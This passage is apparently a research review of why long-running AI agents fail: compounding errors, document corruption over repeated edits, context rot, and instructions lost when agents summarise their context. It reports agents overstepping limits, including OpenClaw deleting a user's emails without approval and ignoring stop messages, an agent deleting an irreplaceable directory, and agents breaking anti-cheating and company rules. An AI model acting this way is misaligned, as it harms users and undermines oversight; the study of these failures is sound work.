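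Lee concludes that agents drift gradually into failure, because the gap in adherence between successful and failed runs was not detectable in the first half of the run. But low adherence could also be a result of a run going badly. An agent that is already in trouble may try unusual tools, and one that gives up early never reaches the tools needed to finish the task. Lee acknowledges that the data are observational. Lee estimated by calculation, not experiment, that restarting the least canonical third of runs at the 75% mark would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%.

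Studies of agents' reasoning find that failure starts much earlier. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) annotated 1,794 runs by coding agents and found that failures typically begin in the first few steps and often stay hidden until the agent can no longer recover. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that the first fault typically occurred 18% of the way through. These findings are compatible with Lee's data, since an agent can call all the usual tools and still draw a wrong conclusion from the results.

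### Damage that builds up in a document

Errors can also accumulate outside the context, in the documents a model edits. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields of work. The test uses round trips, each consisting of an edit and its reverse. For example, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original, so the test needs no separate reference answer. A program converts the document into structured data and scores how much of the original content survives. The full test has ten round trips, or 20 edits.

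Each edit takes place in a new session, so the model can't condition on a record of its earlier mistakes. Damage passes from one edit to the next only through the document.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
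| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The three best models lost about a quarter of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. Scores after two edits were a poor predictor of scores after twenty. For example, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 started out level and finished 16 points apart. Python code was the exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly.

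Most of the damage came from a few large losses, although the average scores make it look gradual. Round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points accounted for about 80% of the damage. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 edits, GPT-5.4's score fell below 60, though the model lost content more slowly as the test went on. The four models tested with basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code scored 6 points lower on average than they did without them.

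Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a clarification published after the paper attracted attention, gives the loss as roughly 19% to 34% for strong models, and under 1% for Python. The score measures how much content survives, not whether the user's task got done or the user was satisfied. The benchmark is a stress test with little human checking between edits, and its tool setup was much simpler than a commercial product, which might check its own edits. Few people ask for an edit and then its exact reverse ten times over, so the percentages don't carry over directly to ordinary work. Still, the study shows that a model can damage a document badly without any sign of trouble, and that in the next session the model will take the damaged version as the original.

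### Which errors agents recover from

In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents that made a mistake went on to solve the task 30.5% of the time. Software agents solved 72% of their tasks, compared with 19% for agents at a terminal. They did better even though their reasoning showed no awareness of the mistake in 76% of cases, whereas the terminal agents usually realised that something was wrong. The software agents had tests and error messages that showed them what had failed, and a passing test then confirmed the repair.

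A test can only reveal an error that affects something it checks, so it won't catch a misreading of what the user wanted, an invented figure in a report or the loss of a file that the test never opens. In one of Rahman and colleagues' examples, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. With no visible error to alert them, agents noticed their first mistake in only about one run in seven, and 84.1% of failed runs ended on a step that looked correct.

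Other models are not much better at finding such mistakes. The best of six frontier models identified the first mistake in fewer than a third of the runs. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, that did better. Using it to pick the best of several attempts raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks done in a computer terminal, from 81.8% to 90.2%. This method selects a better attempt but does not correct the mistakes in the others.

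Often an agent already has the information it needs to recover. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate failed runs and found evidence against the original error in 72% of them, but agents acted on it in only seven of the 95. Sometimes an agent noticed that it was repeating itself and made a new plan, but kept the false belief that had caused the repetition. No agent fully removed the error. These results make agents look worse at recovering than they are, because the sample contains only failures, and a run in which the agent had fixed the error would probably have succeeded.

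Editing an agent's history to hide an error can make its next steps less accurate when the error is still in the environment. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, using two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took 319 unfinished runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a grid, and had one of the two models continue with the history either unchanged or edited. With the history unchanged, 50% of the next few entries were correct. This fell to 44% when the history falsely showed that the agent had entered the right value. It rose to 66% when a truthful note identified the mistake and gave the right value, compared to 51% with an equally long note that had no useful content.

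The clean history in the running-sum task helped because the history was all there was. Here the wrong value was also in the grid, and an agent that reads that an entry is correct has no reason to go back to it. (The note and the false record also differ in wording and position, so truthfulness may not explain the whole difference.)

False reports of failure do harm too. In a second experiment, on everyday apps, Pakhomov and colleagues changed the confirmation that an agent received after writing to a database. When the write had failed, a false success message reduced task success from 45% to 28%. When the write had succeeded, a false failure message reduced task success from 49% to 38%. On tasks where the write added a new record, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in about half of the runs with the false failure message.

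### Rising errors and a falling hazard

Ord now holds that the hazard rate declines with task length, but errors can still become more frequent within a run. Ord's hazard rate comes from comparing different tasks, not from following single runs. It also counts only the failure that ends a run's chance of success, whereas an error rate also includes the mistakes that come afterwards.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of an error at each step until it makes its first one, and a 50% chance at every step after that. By step 100 most runs contain an error, so the average error rate across runs has risen from 1% to 32%. But the chance of a first error is still 1% per step, so if that error is fatal, the agent completes 37% of 100-step tasks, the same as if errors never led to more errors. Self-conditioning reduces success only if the agent could have recovered from the first error and later errors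 prevent that recovery.

For a given average error rate, a long task is more likely to succeed if errors cluster than if they are independent, as *The Deterministic Horizon* notes. Khanal and colleagues miss this when they argue that correlated errors make long tasks exponentially more likely to fail than independent errors would.

In the document experiment, damage accumulated even as the risk of a first large loss fell. For GPT-5.4, that risk was 13.9% in the first round trip and about 5% in each of the last three, counting only documents that had not yet had a large loss. The risk fell without the model editing more carefully, because most of the fragile documents had already had a large loss and many of the later edits repeated ones that the remaining documents had survived.

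## What a longer context does to a model's accuracy

The running-sum experiment suggested that a long context lowers a model's accuracy somewhat, apart from the effect of any errors in it. This decline in accuracy as the input grows is generally called context rot, and it occurs well before the context window is full.

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) gave models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.3 a set of documents and a question. According to *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), the models did best when the relevant passage was at the beginning or end of the input, and more than 30% worse when it was in the middle. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable as inputs grew, even on simple tasks.

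Neither result explains why this happens. A longer input usually also contains more text that looks like the answer, and that may matter more than the length.

### How attention divides a fixed total

A model draws on earlier text through attention. Each attention head, one of many small components that work in parallel, gives every earlier token a score for how relevant it looks. The head turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and then takes a weighted average of the information in the tokens. If the evidence has score $s^*$ and the other tokens have scores $s_j$, the weight on the evidence is

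$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Suppose the evidence is a single token with an attention score of 10 and every other token scores 0. With 1,000 other tokens, the evidence gets 96% of the attention weight. With 30,000 it gets 42%, and with 300,000 only 7%. The evidence loses weight because each irrelevant token takes a very small share and the shares add up, an effect called attention dilution.

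With 1,000 other tokens in the context, adding one competing token that also scores 10 cuts the weight on the evidence from 96% to 49%. Adding 22,000 irrelevant tokens would cut it by the same amount.

A model can make up for dilution by scoring the evidence higher. Offsetting ten times as much irrelevant text takes an increase of only about 2.3 points, because $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. A higher score doesn't help against text so similar to the evidence that its score rises too. The formula therefore allows for harm from both length and similar text, and only experiments can show how much each matters in practice.

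### Whether length alone does harm

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems that models could already solve and inserted up to 30,000 tokens between the information and the question. The problems included school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and short programs. In a separate test, the models had to copy out the information and the question word for word, which showed whether they could still find everything they needed.

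Adding 30,000 tokens of essays to the context lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on multiple-choice problems by 24%, even though the model could still copy 970 of the 1,000 problems perfectly.

The essays might have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space. Accuracy still fell, even when the blank space came first and the information was right before the question. They then masked the filler so the model could not attend to it, but kept the question in its distant position. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's score on the mathematics problems fell from 86% to 67%.

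The researchers then had the model copy out the relevant information and solve the problem in a new, short prompt. Mistral 7B solved 71% of the mathematics problems with no filler and 36% with 26,250 tokens of essays as filler. Copying the information out first raised the second figure to 67%. The model could evidently find the information in the long context but had trouble using it there.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, blames the content of long inputs instead. Each input contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the river's code. Liu kept the length and the position of the statement fixed and varied the text around it. When that text was random numbers, random words or a repeated sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. When it was other statements about secret codes, accuracy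 was 11% to 21% at 8,000 tokens and above.

Liu also measured the share of attention that fell on the right statement. Across 126,473 trials with five models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, the logarithm of that share explained 35% to 58% of the variance in how much less probable the right code became. The logarithm of context length explained 2% to 8%.

The comparison slightly disadvantages length as an explanation, because these contexts ranged only from 512 to 2,048 tokens. But attention was also the better explanation on two models with contexts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, at about 32% compared with 3% for length.

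A more serious problem is that many of the questions could not be answered from the text. Liu drew the nouns in the competing statements from a list of 51, so some of the statements gave the river itself a different code. At 32,000 tokens there were about 50 of these on average, and nothing in the text indicated which code was right. A perfect reader choosing evenly between the right code and 50 others would give the right one a probability of 1 in 51. Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code a probability about 117 times lower than it did with no surrounding text. That is worse than the perfect reader, but a large part of the loss comes from the conflicting codes.

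When no statement contradicted the right one, accuracy was 97% to 100%, and adding a few statements about other nouns made almost no difference. Liu's experiment therefore shows the harm done by contradictions rather than by similar text in general. It doesn't show what similar text alone does in longer contexts, because every context of 4,096 tokens or more contained a contradiction. Agents encounter contradictions too, such as two versions of a file, but the order of events usually shows which version is current. Earlier work that Liu cites is closer to this case, and found that models get worse at reporting the latest value of something as the number of earlier values grows.

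### How far the two studies disagree

Liu's results conflict with those of Du and colleagues on masking. When Liu masked the harmless filler at 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy dropped to about half, although the same filler had barely lowered accuracy when the model could see it. Masking leaves a long gap in the position numbers, which models never encounter in training. This seems to lower accuracy by itself, so Du and colleagues' masked results are not a good measure of the effect of length.

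Blank space is also an unusual input. In Liu's replication on multiple-choice questions, adding 4,096 tokens of blank space cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 59% to 36%, while the same amount of neutral text cut it only to 57.5%.

These objections don't undermine the experiment with essays, because essays are ordinary text and don't offer rival answers to a mathematics problem. Essays may still distract a model, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of length, but an agent's context is also full of ordinary text that it doesn't need at the moment. Liu's own test of neutral text on reasoning questions covered one model and stopped at 4,096 tokens. Quite possibly, small models can look up a fact in a long context with almost no loss of accuracy and still reason less well there, and Liu accepts that the two accounts "are not exclusive".

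Small open models are useful for this kind of work because a researcher can measure their attention directly. Even so, Liu only observed attention and did not change it, so the results don't prove that lost attention causes the errors. Small models are also a poor guide to the size of the effect in larger ones. In Du and colleagues' tests with 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on mathematics and 1 point on multiple choice, and Gemini 2.0 got 6 points better at mathematics. Both still added up variables perfectly, a task on which Llama's score fell by 48%. (The results for Claude are hard to use, because the published figures for two of its tasks are identical.)

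*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) comes close to the missing test of how newer models reason with a lot of visible padding. The prompts for its abstract puzzles were padded with other puzzles, without their solutions. When the prompts grew from 99,000 to 791,000 tokens, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 44.2% to 42.0% and GPT-5.4's from 28.2% to 24.6%, but neither fall was statistically significant. The test could not detect harm done below 99,000 tokens, because that was the length of the shortest prompts.

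### Where the decline begins in current models

OpenAI's MRCR test puts eight identical requests, such as for a poem on a certain subject, into a long conversation and asks the model to reproduce the response to one of them. In the GraphWalks test, the context is a list of links between points, and the model has to find all the points a given number of links from a starting point. *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) tests whether a model can identify which scientific papers a chain of real citations connects.

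| Test | Model | Score at a shorter length | Score at a longer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR, eight requests | GPT-5.4 | 97.3% (4K–8K tokens) | 36.6% (512K–1M) |
| MRCR, eight requests | GPT-5.5 | 98.1% (4K–8K) | 74.0% (512K–1M) |
| MRCR, eight requests | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256K–512K) | 73.8% (512K–1M) |
| MRCR, eight requests | GPT-6 Astra | 100% (256K–512K) | 96.3% (512K–1M) |
| GraphWalks, several links away | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 (256K) | 68.1 (1M) |
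| GraphWalks, several links away | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 (256K) | 79.4 (1M) |
| GraphNIAH | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71% (200K) | 60% (922K) |

The figures for the two newest OpenAI models come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The figures for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 come secondhand from CodingFleet, and the GraphWalks scores from Anthropic come secondhand from Agentpedia.

GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on MRCR now declines only beyond half a million tokens, and the decline is small. In March 2026, models with nominally equal windows still differed widely on the same test. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports that, at a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5%. The number of identical requests stays at eight however long the conversation gets, so GPT-5.4's sharp drop in accuracy must have come from the length itself or from the other text that comes with it.

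On other tasks, accuracy declines at much shorter lengths. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 scored around 95% on RULER, an older test made up largely of finding things, but began to do worse beyond about 40,000 tokens on OOLONG-synth, where it had to keep track of many items at once. The number of items may matter more there than the number of tokens. There seem to be no published results for GPT-6 Astra on tests like OOLONG-synth, so its MRCR score doesn't show that it uses a full window equally well for every task. The task also matters at a fixed length. At a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 when it only had to find the points that link directly to a given one, but 79.4 when it had to follow links outward.

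In *Beyond Context Length*, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) examined what makes a long input hard. They tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 6,550 questions with contexts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. Among questions of the same kind, the expected score was 1.7 points lower at the 75th percentile of length than at the 25th. It was 2.1 points lower when questions needed more evidence and 1.6 points lower when they needed a longer chain of reasoning. The drop with length was 2.0 points when the evidence was scattered and 1.1 points when it was close together. The paper calls the decline with scattered evidence sharp, but two points seems too small a loss for that description. The questions also differed in other ways, so these results are correlations.

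Older and smaller models lose more accuracy as the context gets longer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median loss of 10.4 points. Many of the additional errors were invented answers to questions about things the documents never mentioned. GLM 4.5 Air invented answers to 3% of these questions at 32,000 tokens and 12% at 128,000.

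### Agents that stop searching too early

A model can also fail by stopping before it has looked through everything. When Tran and Saparov asked whether a chain of 16 or more papers connected two others, GPT-5.6 Sol and several other models answered no almost every time. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 68% on a multiple-choice version that always included a right answer. When the researchers added the option that none of the papers was connected, it chose that option 85 times out of 100, its score fell to 14%, and it wrote about half as much reasoning. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 97%. The difficulty of the search caused the failures more than the length of the text did, since neither of the two models tested at several lengths got significantly worse between 200,000 and 922,000 tokens. But with at most 100 questions per setting, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate decline.

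An agent that searches the web fills its context with its own failed attempts. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied four open models (GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.5) with context windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. The questions came from BrowseComp and xbench-DeepSearch, which require searching the web, and BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed collection of documents. Each agent could take up to 100 turns.

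On BrowseComp, no run by any of the four models reached either limit. GLM-4.7 averaged only 28 tool calls per question, yet 58% of its runs ended with the agent giving up or giving a wrong answer that it flagged as not fully verified. Xia and colleagues call these inconclusive search failures. As runs got longer, these failures replaced confident mistakes as the most common bad outcome.

This pattern alone doesn't show that a long context makes agents give up. Harder questions lead to longer searches, and an agent that finds the answer quickly stops. Xia and colleagues partly address this by looking at questions that the same model usually answered correctly. Inconclusive endings were also common among the failures on those questions, so at least some of these runs stopped too early. Among runs of similar length, agents gave up more often when more of their steps had failed. Telling them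 to continue made almost no difference, and GLM-4.7's rate of inconclusive failures went from 58.2% to 57.8%.

Changing the context made a large difference. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B on BrowseComp:

| What happens to the context | Correct | Inconclusive failure | No answer within the limits | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps growing | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0.0% | 21.7 |
| The agent summarises it at 64,000 tokens | 45.0% | 20.2% | 16.0% | 41.7 |
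| The agent summarises it at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 2.4% | 38.0% | 57.7 |
| It keeps only the last three turns' tool results | 43.8% | 33.8% | 4.2% | 40.5 |
| Subagents do parts of the search | 54.0% | 6.4% | 30.4% | 57.4 |

Summarising at 32,000 tokens cut inconclusive failures by 51 points, nearly eliminating them, but raised accuracy by only 12 points. Most of the difference was an increase in runs that used up their turns without an answer. This suggests that many of the agents that gave up would not have found the answer within 100 turns anyway, so only some of them gave up prematurely. The agents that kept going also made more than twice as many tool calls, so part of the gain in accuracy comes from more searching.

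The comparison of two summary thresholds is the study's closest approach to a controlled test of length. The agent had fewer inconclusive failures with the lower threshold, though the difference in accuracy was within the noise. But a summary removes the record of failed searches as well as tokens, and either change could explain the drop in inconclusive failures. Xia and colleagues did not try adding neutral text to a short record of failures, which would separate the two explanations.

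The best remedy depended on the model. Averaged over the three benchmarks, subagents raised Qwen3.5's accuracy from 54.4% to 64.9% and GLM-4.7's from 51.8% to 57.5%. GLM-4.7 did better with summaries at a fixed length, which raised its accuracy to 60.4%.

A user can also leave the context alone and run the agent several times. Xia and colleagues ran each question eight times, discarded the runs in which the agent gave up or ended unsure, and chose among the remaining answers, for example by majority vote. Discarding those runs added 2.6 to 4.9 points compared with choosing among all eight. However, the reliability of an agent's confidence varies a great deal. Qwen3.5's confident answers were right 98% of the time on BrowseComp-Plus but only 69% on xbench-DeepSearch.

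## What is lost when an agent summarises its own context

In Xia and colleagues' experiments, summaries let search agents keep working for longer. But after compaction an agent works from the summary, which may leave out an instruction that still applies. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she said so. It began deleting emails, and she had to run to her computer to stop it. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue explained that the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent "lost my original instruction".

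Yue's explanation is plausible but incomplete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and thought she might have missed one. The loss of an earlier instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after several messages telling it to stop.

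### One compaction, step by step

OpenCode, an open-source harness for coding agents, follows the usual procedure of comparing the number of tokens in the context with a limit after every turn. When the context reaches the limit, the harness compacts it by replacing earlier content with a summary. Harnesses commonly set the limit at 90% to 95% of the context window, but some developers compact much earlier because of context rot, the decline in a model's performance as its context grows. On Amazon Bedrock, the default limit for Claude is 150,000 tokens and the minimum is 50,000, according to AWS's *Compaction*.

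When the context reaches the limit, OpenCode prompts the model to summarise what the agent has done, what it is working on, which files it is changing and what comes next. The summary is also meant to include important technical decisions and "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist".

OpenCode then starts a new context with the system prompt (the harness's standing instructions), the summary and an instruction to continue. The tool results, the model's earlier reasoning and the user's original request are gone, except for whatever the summary repeats.

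Some harnesses keep more than the summary. According to Anthropic, after a compaction Claude Code re-reads up to five files that the agent has worked on, choosing the most recently changed. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, it gives only the file's location. It also reloads the project's main instruction file, but rules that apply only to certain files are missing from the context until the agent opens a matching file. Developers who build their own agents on Claude can keep the last few turns word for word, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*.

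The model has to write the summary without knowing what the agent will need later. In *Slipstream*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined the resulting failures in two open-weight models and found that about 90% were omissions. In one search, the summary left out the candidate who was the right answer, and the agent never considered that person again. Other summaries changed the task. One user wanted calls to a function removed from one file and kept in another, but in the summary this became an instruction to remove them everywhere.

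### Other ways to make room

The simplest alternative to summarising is to delete old tool results and keep the rest of the conversation, including the user's messages. OpenCode can keep the most recent 40,000 tokens of tool output and replace anything older with a short placeholder. This needs no model, so it can't introduce a false statement. If the context still grows too long, the harness has to summarise it.

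A harness can also save the full history to disk before summarising and put the file's location in the summary. The agent can then look up a missing detail, but only if something prompts it to. To save money, the harness can have a smaller model write the summary.

Structured eviction replaces the summary with rules for what to delete. In *Beyond Compaction*, Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) had the agent label each stretch of its work as exploration or action and state which exploration each action relied on. When the context exceeds its limit, a program deletes the oldest finished actions first, because their effects are already in the files. It deletes exploration only once every action that relied on it is gone, and never deletes the user's messages.

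With this method and a limit of 80,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 attempted all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks in a single session and solved 68.25% of them. It solved 68.40% when each task had a fresh session, so the test showed no load effect from leftover history. Because the tasks were unrelated, the agent needed nothing from earlier ones, and the test could not show whether eviction keeps what later work depends on. With a limit of about 50,000 tokens, accuracy stayed about the same, but tasks took up to twice as long because the agent had to explore the same code again.

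Timing also matters, because a token limit triggers a summary regardless of what the agent is doing. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested summaries at fixed intervals on competition mathematics with a small Qwen model. The summaries corrected 1,486 wrong answers but made 1,009 right answers wrong. The researchers then had models check at intervals whether they had just finished a subtask, and summarise only if they had. On web-search tasks, this raised accuracy by 5 to 9 points over no summarising and cost 30% to 70% less per question.

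A developer can also train the model to write better summaries. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent and changed only the model that wrote its summaries, and success on SWE-bench ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. They then trained GLM-4.7-Flash by reinforcement learning, rewarding both its work and its summaries according to whether the final result was correct. Its success rate rose by 5.5 points to 56.0%, though better coding probably accounts for part of the gain. This reward doesn't encourage a model to preserve a rule that the final test doesn't check.

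*Slipstream* lets the agent continue with its old context while another copy of the model writes the summary. A judge model then checks whether the summary contains the facts and plans that the agent used in the meantime. This raised accuracy by up to 8.8 points. But the check covers only about two to four steps on average, so it would probably not catch a summary that omits a prohibition that becomes relevant an hour later.

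### Small effects on benchmark scores

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested several of these methods on long tasks. They used OpenCode throughout, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.3-Codex has a context window of 400,000 tokens, and the other models have windows of about a million.

The tasks came from three benchmarks. In PaperBench, the agent has to reproduce a machine-learning paper from scratch, and the study used three papers. In ProgramBench, the agent gets a program it can run but not read, and has to write a new one that behaves the same way. The scores come from two such programs. In PostTrainBench, the agent has ten hours and one graphics processor to improve a small language model, and the study used two models and three target tests. Each agent attempted each task twice in each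 setting.

The researchers varied the limit that triggers compaction from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest limit, Claude Opus 4.6 compacted about 5 times per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times. At the highest limit, none of the three averaged more than two. Gemini rarely compacted at any limit, so its results provide little evidence about compaction.

Changing the token limit had no measurable effect on the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on PaperBench with the lowest limit and about 0.60 with limits of 260,000 tokens or more. Its ProgramBench scores stayed roughly level. The PostTrainBench scores varied too much to support a conclusion for any model.

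These results don't rule out a moderate effect on the two larger-window models. Each PaperBench score is based on about six runs, and the averages leave out runs that ended without a valid submission. The highest limit was only 38% of a million-token window, so the study mainly compares frequent with infrequent compaction.

At the 160,000-token limit, none of the other methods beat an ordinary summary by the agent's own model, and some did worse on PaperBench. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 both when the harness removed earlier reasoning before the summary and when Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, wrote the summary. With Haiku's summaries, GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.6's score didn't fall measurably in either case. Saving the history to disk didn't help. GPT-5.3-Codex scored only about 0.24 with it, though that drop may be chance, since the method only gives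 the agent one more file to consult.

Salle and colleagues argue that such benchmarks hide most of the damage from compaction, because the goal never changes, no user intervenes and the agent's work stays on disk. An agent that loses track of its progress can open its files and see what it has built.

### Which instructions disappear

ProgramBench also has three rules against cheating. The agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. These rules appear only in the first message, so after a compaction the agent has them only if the summary repeats them. Salle and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 check every summary for each rule. (A person who checked 110 summaries mostly agreed with it.)

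On average, about one of the three rules was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth. Each later summary draws on an earlier one, so a rule that has been dropped is not restored. But part of the increase is probably due to a change in the mix of models. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped the fewest rules and compacted the least often, so most of the tenth summaries must come from the two GPT models.

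| Model | Compactions per run, 160K limit | Rules missing per summary, out of 3 | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 0.51 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 1.76 | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.7 | 2.73 | 80% |

The study also covered 44 real Claude Code sessions. A model extracted 269 instructions that still applied when the context was compacted, and the next summary preserved 81% of them. Only 6.2% of specifications of what to build were missing, compared with 35.9% of instructions on how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of limits on what the agent could touch. A second judge model rated 24.5% of all instructions as missing, rather than 19%, but again far fewer of the specifications.

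Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. The agent needs a specification to know what to do next, but it can carry on without a rule against using the internet, though perhaps not in the way the user wanted. If they are right, summaries tend to leave out the instructions that the agent can't recover elsewhere. The agent can see a half-built feature in the code, but a file that the user said to leave alone looks like any other file.

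Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a much lower figure in *Lost in Context Compaction*, with only 17% of such instructions surviving. They inserted an instruction at the start of a context of about 100,000 tokens and then compacted the context. In one of their three settings, they had joined about 128 separate conversations, and a summary of them all could easily omit a sentence from the first. They mostly tested small or open-weight models, and some of their methods used no language model and kept almost nothing. With contexts of only 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90% in one setting.

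Artificial contexts don't fully explain the low figure. When Wang and colleagues used real constraints from software bug reports, no method kept more than 28.6% of them. For recent coding agents, the 81% from real sessions is probably the better guide, although it covers only one compaction and a long session may have many.

### Whether agents break the missing rules

An agent without a rule may still never break it, either because the occasion doesn't arise or because the agent behaves well without being told. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) made sure the occasion always arose by giving seven models a rule, then some unrelated work, and finally a request they could fulfil only by breaking the rule. For example, company policy forbids emailing anyone outside the company, and the user later asks the agent to send a contract to an external lawyer.

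No model broke a rule with the full history in context, but after one compaction, models broke rules in 30% of runs. Three judge models checked whether 81 of the summaries still included the rule. Agents broke it in none of the 18 cases where the summary included it, and in 40% of the 63 where it was missing. In a separate test on GLM-5.1, Chen removed the rule from a summary by hand, and the agent broke it 60% of the time. When the rule was put back, violations fell to zero. This is good evidence that the missing rule causes the violations, because nothing else about the summary changed.

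Agents that had never seen any rule took the forbidden action in 47% of runs, so an agent that loses the rule seems to break it about as often as one that never had it. That also explains why the type of rule matters so much. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company policies, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for prohibitions that models tend to respect anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number.

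Chen concludes that the model writing the summary, not the agent, drives the failure, but the data show that both matter. With summaries by GLM-5.1, three different agents broke the rules 7% to 13% of the time. With summaries by DeepSeek-V4, the rates were 93% for DeepSeek-V4 itself, 53% for GLM-5.1 and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The 30% figure also comes from very short summaries. As Chen raised the word limit from 15 to 300, the share of rules that survived rose from 23% to 88% and violations fell from 28% to 7%. Repeated compaction had the opposite effect, with violations reaching 78% after four rounds.

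Wang and colleagues re-created Yue's inbox with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. No agent deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, the user sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions. These deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had left out the instruction, and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it.

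Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out, which may be why repeating the instruction did not prevent every deletion. The experiment had no sessions in which the user said "continue" with the full history still in context, so it cannot rule out that some agents took "continue" as permission to delete.

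The evidence from ordinary long tasks is weaker. In ProgramBench, Salle and colleagues checked each rule after each compaction. Agents broke rules that the summary had dropped in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and rules that it had preserved in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). In the Claude Code sessions, agents violated 7 of 24 dropped instructions that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%). Violations were more frequent for dropped rules in both datasets, but either difference could be due to chance. The models that drop the most rules may also be the most inclined to break them.

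In 10 of the 12 runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 broke a ProgramBench rule, the first violation came before any compaction, typically within about 30 steps of the start, so compaction can't explain all the cheating either.

These results fit together if the chance of a violation caused by a lost rule is roughly

$$P(\text{rule lost}) \times P(\text{occasion arises}) \times P(\text{agent breaks it unprompted}).$$

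In Chen's 81 runs, the first factor is 78%, the second is 100% by design and the third is 40%, so their product is 31%. In ProgramBench, the first factor is also high for the GPT models, but the other two are evidently small. How much a lost rule matters therefore depends on how often the agent will have a reason to break it.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

The most direct remedy is to store rules separately and add them back, word for word, after each compaction. When Chen did this, violations after ordinary compaction fell to zero. The added text took up about 47 tokens. The agents completed 99% of similar requests that the rules allowed, so they did not become overcautious.

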